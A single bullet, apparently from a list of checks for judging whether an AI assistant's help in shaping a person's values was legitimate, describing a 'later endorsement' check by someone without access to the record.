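- **Later endorsement.** Weeks afterwards, someone without access to the record asks whether the person still holds the value and accepts the way the assistant helped her form it. A "no" is a reason to reopen the decision, while a "yes" counts for little if the other four checks fail.
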